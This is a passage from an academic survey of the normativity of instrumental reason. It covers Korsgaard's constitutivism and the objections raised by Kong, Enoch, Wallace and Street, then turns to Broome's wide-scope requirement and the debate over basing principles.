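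Hill and Korsgaard's disagreement is partly about what to call the principle. Hill is right that its instructions depend on a person's ends, unlike those of a moral rule. We can tell anyone not to make lying promises without first asking what she is trying to achieve. Korsgaard can accept that difference because her concern is whether the principle's authority depends on people's ends, which Hill's definition doesn't address.

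She traces the authority of both formal imperatives to the fact that the will is a kind of cause. The instrumental principle follows quickly, because means are simply the causes that an agent has available. The route to the categorical imperative is longer:

1. A rational will cannot regard anything outside itself as determining what it does.
2. Since it is a cause, it must have some law by which it determines what to do.
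3. It cannot take this law from outside, so it must be its own law.
4. A will that is not subject to any other law is bound only by principles that are laws because of their universal form. The categorical imperative tells people to act on such principles.

Korsgaard thinks that an action needs both the hypothetical and the categorical imperative. A person makes her action effective by taking the means to her end, and she makes its effects her own by acting on a principle she chooses for herself. If this is correct, the categorical imperative needs no proof beyond what the hypothetical imperative needs.

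The argument is much more convincing for the instrumental principle than for morality. It is easy to accept that someone who sets out to cause a thing has to use causes. But the laws that govern ordinary causes describe what always happens, whereas people can break the laws they give themselves, as the student does tonight, so it is not obvious that a will needs its own law just because causes have laws. Korsgaard also acknowledges that Kant still had to show that the laws people ought to give themselves are ones they would adopt for anyone in their circumstances. Without that step, someone could govern herself by a law that was not a moral one.

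### Kong's defence of Kant's division

Kong thinks Korsgaard makes hypothetical and categorical imperatives too similar. Kant held that hypothetical imperatives are analytic and that the categorical imperative is synthetic, meaning we cannot derive it by analysing something a person already wills. According to Kong, the analytic connection is between willing a particular end and willing the means to it. The student's will to pass contains a will to study, and we do not need a theory of agency to see this. Korsgaard instead derives the instrumental principle from the concept of a rational agent. Kong objects that we could then derive the moral law from the same concept, so it would no longer be synthetic.

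Some of Kong's evidence is doubtful. She quotes a passage in which Korsgaard describes "ought" as a demand to emulate more perfect rational beings, and takes it to express Korsgaard's own view of analytic truth. But Korsgaard seems to be describing an explanation she rejects, the one in the *Groundwork*.

Kong offers a different account of what makes instrumental reason normative. People learn from experience what causes what, and use this knowledge to work out how to get what they want. They reason well if they understand the relevant causes and pursue their ends efficiently, and they can do both without giving themselves a law. Kant said something similar in the *Critique of the Power of Judgement*, where he described rules for producing an object as applications of theoretical knowledge.

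Kong wants to keep moral and instrumental reasoning separate, partly for moral reasons. She borrows G. A. Cohen's example of a Mafioso who has decided to kill someone. On Kong's reading, Korsgaard must say that the Mafioso wills his plan as a universal law just by adopting it, and that he therefore has to abandon it. Kong thinks this confuses moral and instrumental assessments of him. In her view, moral reasoning must be independent of instrumental reasoning to have the authority to criticise how people use it.

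Kong is probably right about Kant, who wrote that principles which presuppose a desire for some object are all empirical and "furnish no practical laws". Korsgaard concedes that he still kept the two imperatives apart in his late work on religion. But she thinks Kant was mistaken, so his texts cannot settle whether her account is correct.

Kong's alternative has trouble explaining what the student does wrong. Kong says that people who fail to respond appropriately to their situation either are not aware enough of their surroundings or lack the relevant experience. But the student knows that she will fail unless she studies, and Howard knows what will happen if he refuses the injections, so neither misunderstands the causes. Kong can then only appeal to the standard of practical efficiency to explain their mistake, and this standard is hard to distinguish from the instrumental principle whose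 authority we wanted to explain.

Korsgaard's later paper also makes the worry about the Mafioso seem less serious. Two principles can have the same source and still require different things. A man can pursue an end very effectively without acting on a principle he could fully will as his own, so Korsgaard can praise the Mafioso's efficiency and condemn his plan.

### Why be an agent?

Even if the instrumental principle applies to all agents, someone might ask why they should care. David Enoch raised this objection in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) against constitutivism, the view that practical norms get their authority from what it is to be an agent. He imagined someone who is content to be a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without whatever aim or commitment is essential to agency. If a constitutivist tells the shmagent that he is not really acting, he can reply that he doesn't care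 what we call it. Similarly, the standards of house-building give a man no reason to build a house, or to care if what he has built is not one. Enoch argued that constitutivists need to show that people have a reason to be agents, and that they cannot find this reason in the nature of agency.

Constitutivists usually reply that agency is different because nobody can opt out of it. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard argued that people have no choice but to act, since choosing not to act is also a kind of action. Anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already deliberating, which is something agents do.

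Korsgaard's later paper repeats a thought experiment that supports this reply. A woman knows that a device in her brain is programming all her thoughts today. She decides to spend the morning working, then realises that the device must have made her decide this. She rebels and decides to go shopping, then realises that the device must have caused that decision too. Trying to outguess the device will never help her decide what to do, so she has to ignore it and choose as if she were free. Korsgaard concludes that doubts about whether we are really active can have no effect on what we do.

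The example shows that the woman has to make up her mind, but it does not show that she is free, because the device is still controlling her thoughts. Similarly, people may be unable to avoid treating the instrumental principle as binding even though it is not. Enoch made the related point that a man who found himself playing chess and could not stop might still have no reason to try to checkmate his opponent.

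The reply from inescapability works best against someone who sincerely wants to know whether to be an agent, since he already cares about reasons. It works less well against a sceptic who asks only to show that constitutivists have no answer. *Practical Nihilism* objects that Korsgaard leaves room for such a sceptic. Instrumentalism lies between richer theories of practical reason and nihilism. If that position is unstable, instrumentalists could move to a richer theory, as Korsgaard wants, or become nihilists. She assumes that nihilism is not an option for anyone who has to decide what to do. If it is, her argument is incomplete.

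Inescapability is also hard to reconcile with Korsgaard's argument about the derailed agent. If the student cannot avoid being an agent, repeatedly going to the cinema does not put her agency at risk. If she can stop being an agent, Enoch may ask why she should mind. Korsgaard could reply that agency comes in degrees, since people cannot avoid acting but can do it well or badly, and that the student is doing it badly tonight. Enoch could then ask why she should do it well, and Korsgaard would have to answer that the student herself decided to pass the exam.

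## Whether a requirement on means needs requirements on ends

On Korsgaard's account, the instrumental principle binds the student because she has committed herself to passing, and it does not bind the classmate who would merely like to pass. A philosopher can accept this and still think that people may commit themselves to anything they like. But Korsgaard also claims that people are required to take the means to their ends only if there are principles directing them to adopt certain ends. If she is right, philosophers who accept the instrumental principle as the only principle of practical reason hold an incoherent view.

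### From commitment to reasons for ends

*The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* quotes Korsgaard's distinction between two versions of the instrumental principle, but disputes the use she makes of it. On the first version, you have a reason to take the means if you have a reason to pursue the end; on the second, you have one if you are simply *going to* pursue the end. Korsgaard objects that the second version derives a reason from a mere fact about what someone will do. On that version, Jo, who is going to murder Jay, would have a reason to fetch the cleaver. The first version avoids this result, but it derives the reason for the means from a reason for the end, and we then have to explain the reason for the end.

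Korsgaard also argues from what it takes to stay committed to an end. Someone who does so when she is tired or tempted will ask herself why, and Korsgaard thinks she needs an answer that is "something better, moreover, than the fact that this is what I wanted yesterday" (quoted by Wallace).

Korsgaard does not number her premises, but her argument seems to be this:

1. The instrumental principle applies only to ends that an agent wills.
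2. To will an end is to be committed to it in a way that does not lapse merely because a contrary desire is stronger.
3. An agent can be committed in this way only if she thinks she has a reason to pursue the end, beyond having once wanted it.
4. Her reason cannot always be that the end is a means to something else, so she must think she has reason to pursue some ends for their own sake.
5. She can be right about this only if there are principles that settle which ends are worth adopting.
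6. If she is wrong about it, she has no reason to pursue the end, and therefore no reason to take the means.
7. So the instrumental principle has no authority unless there are also principles about ends.

The first two premises contain the claim about commitment. Wallace rejects the third. Sharon Street, a critic of Korsgaard's, rejects the fifth if it means that the principles must be the same for everyone.

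Korsgaard gives three versions of her conclusion, each weaker than the one before. She writes that hypothetical imperatives cannot exist without categorical ones, "or anyway" without principles directing us to certain ends, "or anyway" without something that gives our ends normative status. The third version does not depend on required ends. An end has normative status for someone if she has reason to pursue it, and she can have reason to pursue an end that nobody is required to adopt. Reath, in *Setting Ends for Oneself through Reason*, gives learning to bake bread and improving one's Italian as examples. He adds that, by general agreement, Kant did not think reason requires any final ends apart from moral ones, and that most Kantians share Kant's view. A Kantian who needs required ends will therefore have to find them in morality.

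*The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* denies that instrumental reason needs support of any of these kinds. Its example is a man who is determined to lose twenty pounds and concludes that he must give up chocolate to do it. He cannot consistently keep to his decision while refusing to give up chocolate, so he faces a demand that comes entirely from his own will. He may simply prefer to lose weight, without thinking that he *ought* to, and the paper counts this preference as a "subjective" reason that is enough for the first version of the principle.

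The example shows that a demand for consistency can arise from a decision alone. But a preference, such as Jo's for Jay's death, does not count in favour of anything just because we call it a reason. Korsgaard can grant that the dieter would be inconsistent and still ask why he should mind, if he has no reason to lose weight.

### The man who drops his ends

Suppose that on Sunday Martin decides to run a marathon. He believes he will have to train before work, so he sets his alarm for six. When it rings on Monday it is dark and raining, and he gives up the marathon and goes back to sleep. At breakfast he decides to learn to bake bread, but gives that up when the dough sticks to his fingers. In the evening he decides to improve his Italian, and gives that up when he reaches the subjunctive.

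Martin never violates the instrumental principle, because an agent can comply with it by dropping the end, and he always does. On Sunday night he intended both to run the marathon and to train. When the alarm rang, he gave up both intentions at the same time, so he never intended to run the marathon while believing that he had to intend to train and not intending to train. The same is true of the bread and the Italian.

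James Skidmore imagined a man who does violate the requirement on means. The man says he is going to spend the weekend at the ocean. He knows that the last bus leaves in an hour and that he has no other way of getting there, but he hates buses and won't take this one. He still goes on talking about how wonderful the beach will be. Martin would have cancelled the weekend as soon as he remembered that he hated buses. Martin also differs from the student who was derailed every day of the week, because she kept her decisions but failed to act on them.

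Martin was probably never committed to anything, though. *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (2001) begins with the king in *The Little Prince*, who wants above all to be obeyed and so fits his commands to what he expects his subject to do. He forbids the little prince to yawn, and when the prince says he can't help it, the king commands him to yawn. Martin's decisions are like this king's commands. He decides to train, but only for as long as he feels like it, so his decision never makes him do anything he would not have done anyway. By the second premise, he has not willed an end, so the principle does not apply to him and he still does not violate it.

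The instrumental principle gives Martin no reason to hold on to his end, because he satisfies the principle by giving the end up. Reath argues that committing to an end creates an additional reason to pursue it, but that reason lasts only until the agent rescinds the commitment, and Martin does so within seconds.

Martin might have wanted to run the marathon for the sake of his health. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* makes this point about a dieter, who should not simply give up losing weight if his long-term health depends on it. But Martin can also give up the goal of staying healthy as soon as pursuing it becomes unpleasant. The paper follows Kant in ending this series of goals with happiness, which nobody decided to pursue and nobody can avoid pursuing. Korsgaard thinks Kant was confused here. If people only want happiness, that does not require them to do anything. If they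 will it, they are free not to, since Kant himself held that people choose their ends freely. And if reason required them to seek happiness, that requirement would not be hypothetical. This seems right. Martin no doubt wants to be happy while he lies in bed, but we would still need a principle to explain why he should act on that wish when he would rather sleep.

That leaves whatever made the marathon worth running on Sunday. Martin knew then that some mornings would be dark and wet. If the rain has taught him nothing new about how hard training will be, he has no better reason to stop on Monday than he had on Sunday not to start. A woman who gives up her training because it is ruining her knees may be reasonable, and Korsgaard allows people to give up an end when they decide that it is not worth the means. But to distinguish this woman from Martin, we have to ask how much the race was worth,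 and the instrumental principle does not help us answer that.

The example therefore partly supports Korsgaard. If the instrumental principle were the only principle of practical reason, nobody could criticise Martin for living in a way that will never get him anything he sets out to get. But this shows only that the principle requires very little on its own. Korsgaard concludes that on its own it has no authority at all, even over someone who holds on to an end. To reach that conclusion she needs the third premise, which implies that nobody holds on to an end without thinking there is a reason to.

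### Commitment without endorsement

Wallace thinks people do this quite often. He imagines being in a spiteful mood and resolving to burn all his roommate's books. He does not think this is the best thing to do, and he may not believe there is anything good about it. It is still his own resolution, and he could fail to carry it out, for instance by overlooking the cookbooks in the kitchen.

Korsgaard argues that a choice belongs to the agent, rather than to the forces at work in her, only if she accepts a general principle about what she has reason to do. Without such a principle, Korsgaard argues, nothing would count as failing to follow through. Wallace agrees that it must be possible to fail, but argues that a plan to burn all the cookbooks makes failure possible even if the person who has the plan doesn't think it justified.

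Korsgaard also considers a "heroic existentialist", who sees nothing independently good in his end but takes his own act of will to give him a reason to pursue it. Wallace thinks commitment does not involve even this much. As the agent throws the books on the fire, he can tell himself that he has resolved to do it, which is better than saying that he wanted to yesterday, but he need not regard his resolution as a justification.

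Wallace thinks Korsgaard makes willing too similar to believing. Saying "It is raining, but I don't believe it" is paradoxical, because to believe something is to be committed to its truth. But "I really ought to stay and work, but I'm going to the beach" makes sense, though the speaker may be weak-willed.

Wallace concedes that commitments of this kind are often fragile. Someone who thinks he should spend next Saturday in the office reading admissions files can hardly plan to stay at home and watch the game, because he will be hoping he doesn't. The man burning the books would almost certainly stop if he became interested in a football match on television. But he might be more persistent about other things. Wallace describes deciding to go out for a bottle of rum while thinking he really shouldn't. He keeps looking even after finding the first shop closed and the second out of rum.

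The third premise is therefore false of commitments in general, though it is plausible for those that have to last for months. Korsgaard could weaken it to say that an agent must find her end attractive in some way. Wallace would accept this, since he thinks anger and desire make actions look good to people who do not believe those actions are good. But then the fourth premise no longer follows, because a man can find rum attractive without thinking he has a reason to buy it.

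The instrumental principle still seems to bind him, as it bound the man who could not be bothered to charge his controller. If he is set on getting the rum and knows that only one shop in town is open, he is irrational not to intend to drive there. Wallace denies that this gives the man any reason to drive there. Like Broome, he takes the principle to govern the combination of attitudes, so the man could also comply by giving up on the rum and going to bed, as many of us would say he should.

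### Wallace's explanation from belief

If the man has no reason to buy the rum, we need some other explanation of why his combination of attitudes is irrational. Wallace finds one in the man's beliefs. Wallace assumes that people intend only what they believe they can do. For example, someone may want global warming to stop immediately while knowing that it won't, but she can't intend to stop it immediately.

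Applied to the student, who intends to pass but does not intend to study, the explanation is that she believes three things:

1. It is possible that I will pass.
2. It is possible that I will pass only if I intend to study.
3. I do not intend to study.

She has the first belief because she intends to pass, and the third because she is at least minimally aware of her own mind. The three beliefs conflict, so she is irrational by the ordinary standards for beliefs, whether or not passing is worthwhile. The same explanation applies equally to the rum.

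Few means are strictly necessary, but Wallace has a good answer to this. He must leave home by half past ten to teach at eleven, although a helicopter could in principle land at 10.50 and take him to his office. When people decide what to do, they disregard such possibilities. They can also disregard options they have ruled out for moral reasons, such as stealing a neighbour's car.

Wallace himself considers the objection that the student could make her beliefs consistent by falsely coming to believe that she intends to study, and still not have taken the means to her end. He replies that people normally know what they intend, so this false belief would itself be irrational. The only rational way for her to keep her end and have consistent beliefs is to form the intention to study.

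Brunero (2005), in *Two Approaches to Instrumental Rationality and Belief Consistency*, argues that this reply gets the order of belief and intention wrong. People's beliefs about their intentions are supposed to track what they already intend. If the student first decided to believe that she intends to study, and then formed the intention to make the belief true, the belief would not be tracking an existing intention. Normally she has to change her intention first, and she needs a reason to do so that does not come from her beliefs about herself.

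Brunero also argues that "possible" has two meanings in the student's beliefs. In one sense, passing is possible for her because she could sit down and study. She does believe this. But it is true whether or not she intends to study, so her second belief would be false in this sense. In a narrower sense, something is possible for her only if she can bring it about given her other intentions. The second belief is true in that sense, but there is no reason to think she holds the first belief. People often notice that they are not doing what their ends require, and a student who notices this may well think, "At this rate I'm not going to pass", while still intending to pass.

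Wallace could say that a *rational* student would believe that passing is possible in the narrower sense. But Brunero points out that Wallace would then be using the instrumental principle to explain why she should have that belief, when he had hoped to use her beliefs to explain the principle. This is the most serious difficulty for Wallace, because it arises even for someone who knows what she believes and intends.

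Brunero's last objection is about someone who doesn't notice that she lacks an intention. Alice intends to pass a test and knows that she has to study, but she forgets to form an intention to study. She doesn't believe that she lacks this intention, because she has never thought about it. Her beliefs are consistent, but her plans leave out studying. Wallace could deny that Alice is irrational, as Lee does with people who forget, but he would then be defending a narrower principle than the one he set out to explain.

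So the explanation from belief fails, but the man looking for rum is still a counterexample to the third premise. Korsgaard would have to say either that he endorses his end after all or that he makes no mistake when he refuses to drive to the only open shop, and neither claim is believable.

Her view does better with reasoning about helpful rather than necessary means, which makes up the larger part of practical reasoning. Wallace gives the example of someone who has to write a conference paper by the summer. Starting tomorrow might be a good idea, but it isn't strictly necessary. He thinks the standards for this broader kind of reasoning probably do apply only to ends that people endorse.

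### Street and the values people already have

Suppose that Korsgaard is right about long-term commitments, so that Martin will never finish his training unless he thinks the marathon is worth running. Street argues that he could be correct to think so even if no principle about ends holds for everyone. She is a constructivist, so she thinks truths about reasons depend on the point of view of someone who values things, not on independent facts. Korsgaard is a constructivist too, but she thinks that certain values follow from this point of view for anyone who has it. Street denies this, which is why she calls her position Humean, and holds that what Martin has reason to do depends on what he values.

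This is often enough to justify criticising him. If he cares more about his health than about an hour in bed, and running is the only exercise he will ever do, he makes a mistake by his own standards when he gives it up because of the rain. He makes no mistake if he has no lasting values, and Street accepts results of this kind. In her view, a being that took nothing to be a reason would not violate any requirement to value things, because it would not be an agent.

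In 2012 Street objected to claims such as "if you are an agent, you must value your humanity", which Korsgaard had defended. "Must" might express a normative truth that is independent of anyone's point of view, but constructivists do not think such truths exist. Or it might express a conceptual truth, like "to be a parent, one must have children". But the definition of a parent gives nobody a reason to have children, and Street thinks the definition of an agent likewise gives nobody a reason to value humanity.

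Kantians can reply that Street accepts the instrumental principle and has herself described it as a conceptual truth. Since the principle gives reasons to anyone pursuing an end, a conceptual truth can give people reasons. Kantians then observe that some means are necessary for every end, a point that Alan Gewirth made central to his moral theory in 1978. People need to be alive and have some freedom to play chess, study philosophy or start a family. Everyone who has any ends therefore has reason to secure life and some freedom, whatever else they prefer.

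This leaves Street with a dilemma. If she rejects the instrumental principle, she can no longer explain how people's values give them reasons to act, and she becomes a sceptic. If she keeps it, she has to accept that some reasons apply to every agent, and she becomes a Kantian.

Street should keep the principle, and it is not clear that this would make her a Kantian. She can say that people have reason to stay alive because they must be alive to pursue nearly all of the ends they happen to have. That is a fact about means, and it does not determine which ends anyone should adopt. The reason it gives people can also be limited. For example, a martyr who plans to die for his cause on Friday has a reason to stay alive until Friday, and Martin has a reason to stay alive while he lies in bed but no reason to get up.

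The dilemma would not help Korsgaard even if it worked. The Kantian who uses it assumes that people have reason to take the means to their ends whether or not those ends are good, and Korsgaard's stronger claim is that this assumption is false.

### The further step to morality

Even if people need reasons for their ends, those reasons could all be selfish. A principle that everyone should seek their own happiness would be a principle about ends, and it would give Martin a reason to persevere with at least some of his projects. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* points out that self-interest can also support rules that look moral, an idea found in the second book of Plato's *Republic*. People are better off if everyone accepts some restraint. But if self-interest is the only basis for the rules, someone who would gain by breaking one may have no sufficient reason to keep it.

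Reath shows that Kantians can also evaluate ends without appealing to morality. He distinguishes judging that an end is worth choosing from committing oneself to it, and he thinks reason supplies standards for making that judgement. A person should examine the end critically and be able to say what is attractive about it. Her judgement should be stable over time, and she should compare it with other people's. Reath believes that a consideration is a good reason *because* it holds up in this kind of deliberation, so he does not need a separate list of valuable ends. Martin fails the test of stability, so we can criticise him for the way he takes up and abandons ends, without claiming that anyone has to run marathons.

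This is enough for the weakest version of Korsgaard's conclusion, that something must give our ends normative status. It is also the most plausible version, because required ends would not explain why people must take the means to optional ones. Herman (2007) argues that morality applies first to people's ends and only secondarily to their actions. If so, there may be ends that everyone must adopt, and for Kant the happiness of others is one of them. But a duty to care about other people's happiness does not explain why Martin has to buy flour if he is going to bake bread for himself.

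Tenenbaum (2019), in *Formalism and constitutivism in Kantian practical philosophy*, raises a similar worry about constitutivists, who derive norms from the nature of agency. He thinks they can answer some versions of Enoch's objection by saying that nobody can avoid being an agent. But they still seem unable to explain how the norms of agency relate to the particular ends an agent pursues, and this leaves people alienated from the norms. If someone told Martin to keep kneading because he would otherwise fall short as an agent, he could fairly reply that his concern was the bread. Tenenbaum believes that Kantians can avoid the problem by treating categorical principles as formal. A formal principle would concern *how* Martin wills any of his ends, including the bread, without giving him another end. This answer is promising, but a Kantian who adopts it no longer needs to say that instrumental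 reason depends on required ends.

To reach morality, Korsgaard has to show that a person's reasons for her ends commit her to taking other people into account. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) she argued that people must value their own humanity because it is the source of all their reasons. She acknowledged that this does not give them obligations to anyone else, and argued separately that reasons are public. *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* examines two of her other arguments, from the spontaneity of the will and from a regress of reasons, and concludes that neither provides the foundation she wants.

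The Mafioso example shows why Korsgaard needs an extra step to get from valuing one's own humanity to valuing other people's. The Mafioso may be sure that his family's power is worth pursuing for its own sake, and he may have thought about it carefully and stood by it for thirty years. He may also value his own humanity a great deal. None of this gives him a reason to care about the humanity of the man he has decided to kill.

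## Broome's requirement: take the means or drop the end

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a ruler who, like the Mafioso, has an end that involves murder. He intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If he does not intend to kill the rival, he is incoherent in the same way as the student with the exam. Studying would be a good way for the student to become coherent, but nobody thinks the ruler ought to become coherent by planning a murder.

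John Broome's account of the instrumental principle lets us criticise the ruler's attitudes without recommending murder. He takes the principle to forbid a certain combination of attitudes, so the ruler can comply by deciding to give up power.

### Two places to put "ought"

If people ought to intend whatever they believe necessary to their ends, the ruler ought to intend to kill his rival. This is the same bootstrapping problem that arose for the student who believed she had to cheat. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, credits Michael Bratman with showing that people cannot create reasons in this way. If an end is pointless, stupid or harmful, adopting it does not change that.

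Weakening "ought" to "has a reason" does not help much. In *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, Way imagines someone at a fair who intends to ride the rollercoaster and believes that she must stand in line to do so. She may well have some reason to stand in line, even if she ought to be somewhere else. But people often fail to do what they have some reason to do, usually because they have better reasons to do something else, and this need not be a mistake. If she intends to ride the rollercoaster but does not intend to stand in line, she is making a mistake, and the weaker principle does not explain what that mistake is. Even the weaker conclusion is also hard to accept in the ruler's case.

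Broome's solution is to change how much of the principle the word "ought" governs, which logicians call its scope. Let E mean that the agent intends the end, B that she believes she will reach it only if she intends the means, and M that she intends the means. O(…) means that she ought to be as the brackets describe, ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". The two versions are:

- Narrow scope: (E ∧ B) → O(M)
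- Wide scope: O((E ∧ B) → M)

On the narrow-scope version, if the agent has the end and the belief, she ought to intend the means. On the wide-scope version, she ought to be such that, if she has the end and the belief, she intends the means. An "if … then" statement of this kind is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The wide-scope version is therefore equivalent to O(not-E or not-B or M), meaning that she ought to either lack the end, lack the belief or intend the means.

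If the narrow-scope version is true and the ruler has the end and the belief, we can infer O(M), that he ought to intend the killing, by modus ponens (the inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q"). We cannot infer O(M) this way from the wide-scope version, because the whole "if … then" statement is inside the brackets. We know only that the statement ought to be true of the ruler, and it would be true of him if he gave up his end.

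A counterexample confirms that the inference is invalid. Suppose the ruler ought to give up power and leave his rival alone. If he did, he would not have the end, so the statement in the brackets would be true of him. The wide-scope version therefore holds. He now has the end and the belief, but it is false that he ought to intend the killing.

Broome compares the invalid inference to a familiar fallacy about necessity. Necessarily, if Maria is a mother, she has a child. Maria is a mother. It does not follow that she necessarily has a child, because she might never have had one.

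On the usual logic of "ought", we can infer O(M) if the agent *ought* to have the end and the belief. This seems right. If a surgeon ought to intend to save her patient, and ought to believe that she can do so only if she intends to operate, then she ought to intend to operate. The ruler ought not to have his end, so we cannot draw the same conclusion about him.

Broome's own formula divides B into two beliefs. The agent believes that the end will come about only if the means does, and that the means will come about only if she intends it. In his example, the Queen intends to catch a plane at ten tomorrow and believes that she will catch it only if she is awake at six. If she expects to be awake then anyway, because she is getting up at five to feed the corgis, she can be rational without intending to be awake at six.

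### The eight combinations

The student may have or lack each of the three attitudes, which makes eight combinations.

| Intends to pass | Believes she will pass only if she intends to study | Intends to study | Wide-scope version | Narrow-scope version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Satisfied | Applies, satisfied |
| Yes | Yes | No | Violated | Applies, violated |
| Yes | No | Yes | Satisfied | Does not apply |
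| Yes | No | No | Satisfied | Does not apply |
| No | Yes | Yes | Satisfied | Does not apply |
| No | Yes | No | Satisfied | Does not apply |
| No | No | Yes | Satisfied | Does not apply |
| No | No | No | Satisfied | Does not apply |

Both versions count only one student as incoherent, the one who intends to pass, believes that she must intend to study, and does not intend to study. The other seven are coherent, though they may be making other mistakes. For example, a student who intends to pass but thinks she already knows the material can coherently spend the evening at the cinema, even if she is wrong and will fail. A student who does not intend to pass may still plan to study because she likes the subject.

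The versions differ about what happens when the incoherent student withdraws from the exam. On the narrow-scope version, she ought to intend to study, and withdrawing frees her from this requirement without her having met it. On the wide-scope version, withdrawing is one way of doing what she ought to do. The wide-scope version seems more accurate because the exam is optional, and if she decides that the qualification is not worth an evening's work, she has not failed to do anything she ought to have done.

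### From "ought" to "rationality requires"

Broome is the best-known defender of the wide-scope reading, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Thomas Hill (1973) and Stephen Darwall (1983) with defending it earlier. The wide-scope reading fits Darwall's view of Jo and the cleaver.

In *Normative Requirements* (1999), Broome argued that correct reasoning follows normative requirements rather than reasons, and that philosophers had made mistakes by confusing the two. *A Problem for the Unity of Normativity* illustrates this with someone who wants to poison a wealthy aunt for her money. On Broome's account, wanting to kill her "normatively requires" giving her cyanide, but this implies only a wide-scope "ought". The poisoner ought not to want to kill her while failing to give her cyanide, and can comply by giving up the aim.

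At that stage, Broome still used "ought" for requirements of rationality, which implied that people have reason to comply with them. He withdrew this implication in his 2005 paper, writing that he had never had grounds for it and had simply been "careless". He distinguished being subject to a requirement from having a reason to comply with it, as Foot had done with etiquette. Broome calls a set of requirements normative only if, necessarily, people have reason to do whatever it requires. He was now agnostic about whether the requirements of rationality are normative in this sense.

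This changes the formula from O((E ∧ B) → M) to R((E ∧ B) → M), where R stands for "rationality requires". Broome may still need wide scope, even though a rational requirement on the ruler to intend the killing would not imply that he ought to intend it. Way argues in *The Symmetry of Rational Requirements* that narrow-scope requirements are implausible even when they are only requirements of rationality. Suppose a man intends to do something obviously crazy. If he comes to his senses and gives it up without having taken the means, it is hard to believe that he has failed to do something rationality required of him.

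Broome (2007), in *Is rationality normative?*, distinguished three claims that someone might make about the student, who is rationally required to be coherent:

- Strong normativity: she ought to be coherent because rationality requires it.
- Medium normativity: the fact that rationality requires it is a reason for her to be coherent, though other reasons may outweigh this one. If having contradictory beliefs would somehow prevent a war, for instance, a person might have better reason to be incoherent.
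- Weak normativity: she has some reason to be coherent, but this reason need not be the fact that rationality requires it.

Broome was inclined to accept medium normativity, but could not find a satisfactory argument even for weak normativity. He considered the popular view that being rational consists in responding correctly to reasons. If this were true, rationality might never require anything that people had no reason to do. But if the fish on your plate contains salmonella and you have no evidence that it does, you have a reason not to eat it, yet you can eat it without being irrational. Defenders of the view usually reply that being rational consists in responding to the reasons people *believe* they have. But people can be mistaken about their reasons, so this would not show that they have any actual reason to do what rationality requires.

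Broome gives his most developed account in his book *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), which he summarised in *Précis* (2015). He now believed that when rationality requires something of a person, this is a reason for the person to do it. But he wrote, "I cannot demonstrate it", so he made sure that none of the book's arguments depended on it. He also held that requirements on intentions are independent of requirements on beliefs, which conflicts with Wallace's explanation from belief.

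Broome has continued to separate rationality from reasons. In a 2021 paper, whose abstract appears in his *Recent Writings on Normativity and Rationality, to 6 July 2023*, he argued that how rational a person is depends only on her mind. Two diners with the same beliefs and intentions must therefore be equally rational, even if only one of them has salmonella in her fish and so has a reason not to eat it.

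Broome's later account claims less than his earlier one and is easier to defend. In 1999 he held that the student was doing something she ought not to do. By 2013 he held that she was irrational and thought she had a reason not to be, but he could not prove that she had one. Niko Kolodny doubts that there is any such reason.

### Are the ways out equally rational?

Suppose the student notices that she does not intend to study. She can form the intention, withdraw from the exam or persuade herself that she will pass anyway. She would satisfy the wide-scope requirement in each case, but persuading herself that she will pass anyway looks like wishful thinking. Mark Schroeder and Kolodny object that wide-scope requirements treat these responses as equally good. (Korsgaard made a similar objection in 2009.)

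In Schroeder's main example, a man believes that he ought to do something but does not intend to do it. He can become coherent by forming the intention or by giving up the belief. If he gives up the belief *because* he is not going to act on it, he is rationalising, which is clearly worse than following his conscience. Way points out that the same problem arises for means and ends. It usually seems resolute to take the means because one is going to pursue the end, and irresolute to give up the end because one is not going to take the means. It seems worse still to give up the belief that the means is necessary because one is not going to take it.

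Way accepts that these differences are real, but denies that the wide-scope requirement has to explain them. He thinks we also need basing principles, which concern the grounds on which people form and give up their attitudes. There are other reasons to accept such principles. If a woman has excellent evidence that her business will succeed, it is rational to believe that it will. But if she ignores the evidence and believes it only because she wants it to be true, she is not being rational in believing it. Similarly, the student who persuades herself that she will pass anyway has coherent attitudes, but she has changed her belief on bad grounds, since not wanting to study is no evidence that she can pass without studying.

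Schroeder anticipated a reply of this kind. He argued that if another principle forbids a person to give up his belief about what he ought to do, the only way left to become coherent is to form the intention. The wide-scope requirement would then amount to the narrow-scope one. Way answers that basing principles only rule out giving up a belief on bad *grounds*. The student could still find last year's paper, see that she can already answer every question, and reasonably conclude that she does not need to study.

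The danger of collapse also seems smaller for the instrumental requirement than for conscience. Even if the evidence requires the student to keep her belief, she can still choose between studying and withdrawing. She would have to study only if she also had to keep her end, and in that case having to study would be no objection to the wide-scope account. Way and Brunero both allow that rationality sometimes requires a particular attitude. A defender of the wide-scope account only has to deny that the student must intend to study *merely* because she has the end and the belief.

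*The Normativity of Rationality* raises the opposite worry, that further principles might make wide-scope requirements redundant. This seems unlikely. The student may have thought carefully about whether to take the exam and have good evidence that she needs to study, in which case her intention and her belief are both well grounded. She has not formed an intention to study, so there is no third attitude whose grounds we could criticise. To explain what has gone wrong, we still have to mention the combination of her intention, her belief and the missing intention to study.

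According to Way, Broome had independently arrived at a similar answer while drafting his book. In the published version, he supplements his requirements with "basing permissions", which specify when a person may hold one attitude on the basis of others. The student may reason from her end and her belief to an intention to study, but nothing requires her to. Broome acknowledged a difficulty with these permissions in *Synchronic requirements and diachronic permissions* (2015). Each requirement seems to have a corresponding permission, but he could find no systematic relation between them. It is therefore puzzling that people who reason as permitted generally end up satisfying the requirements.

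Schroeder and Kolodny's objection therefore shows that the wide-scope requirement is only part of an account of rationality, as Way and Broome already accept. In *Why be rational?*, Kolodny (2005) goes further and concludes that not all rational requirements have wide scope, so bootstrapping returns if people always have reason to comply with them. His argument depends on the claim that some requirements govern how people revise their attitudes rather than which combinations of attitudes they have.

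### Bringing the bad conclusion back

On Broome's account, we cannot infer by modus ponens that the ruler ought to intend the killing. Some philosophers think we can reach a similar conclusion in other ways.

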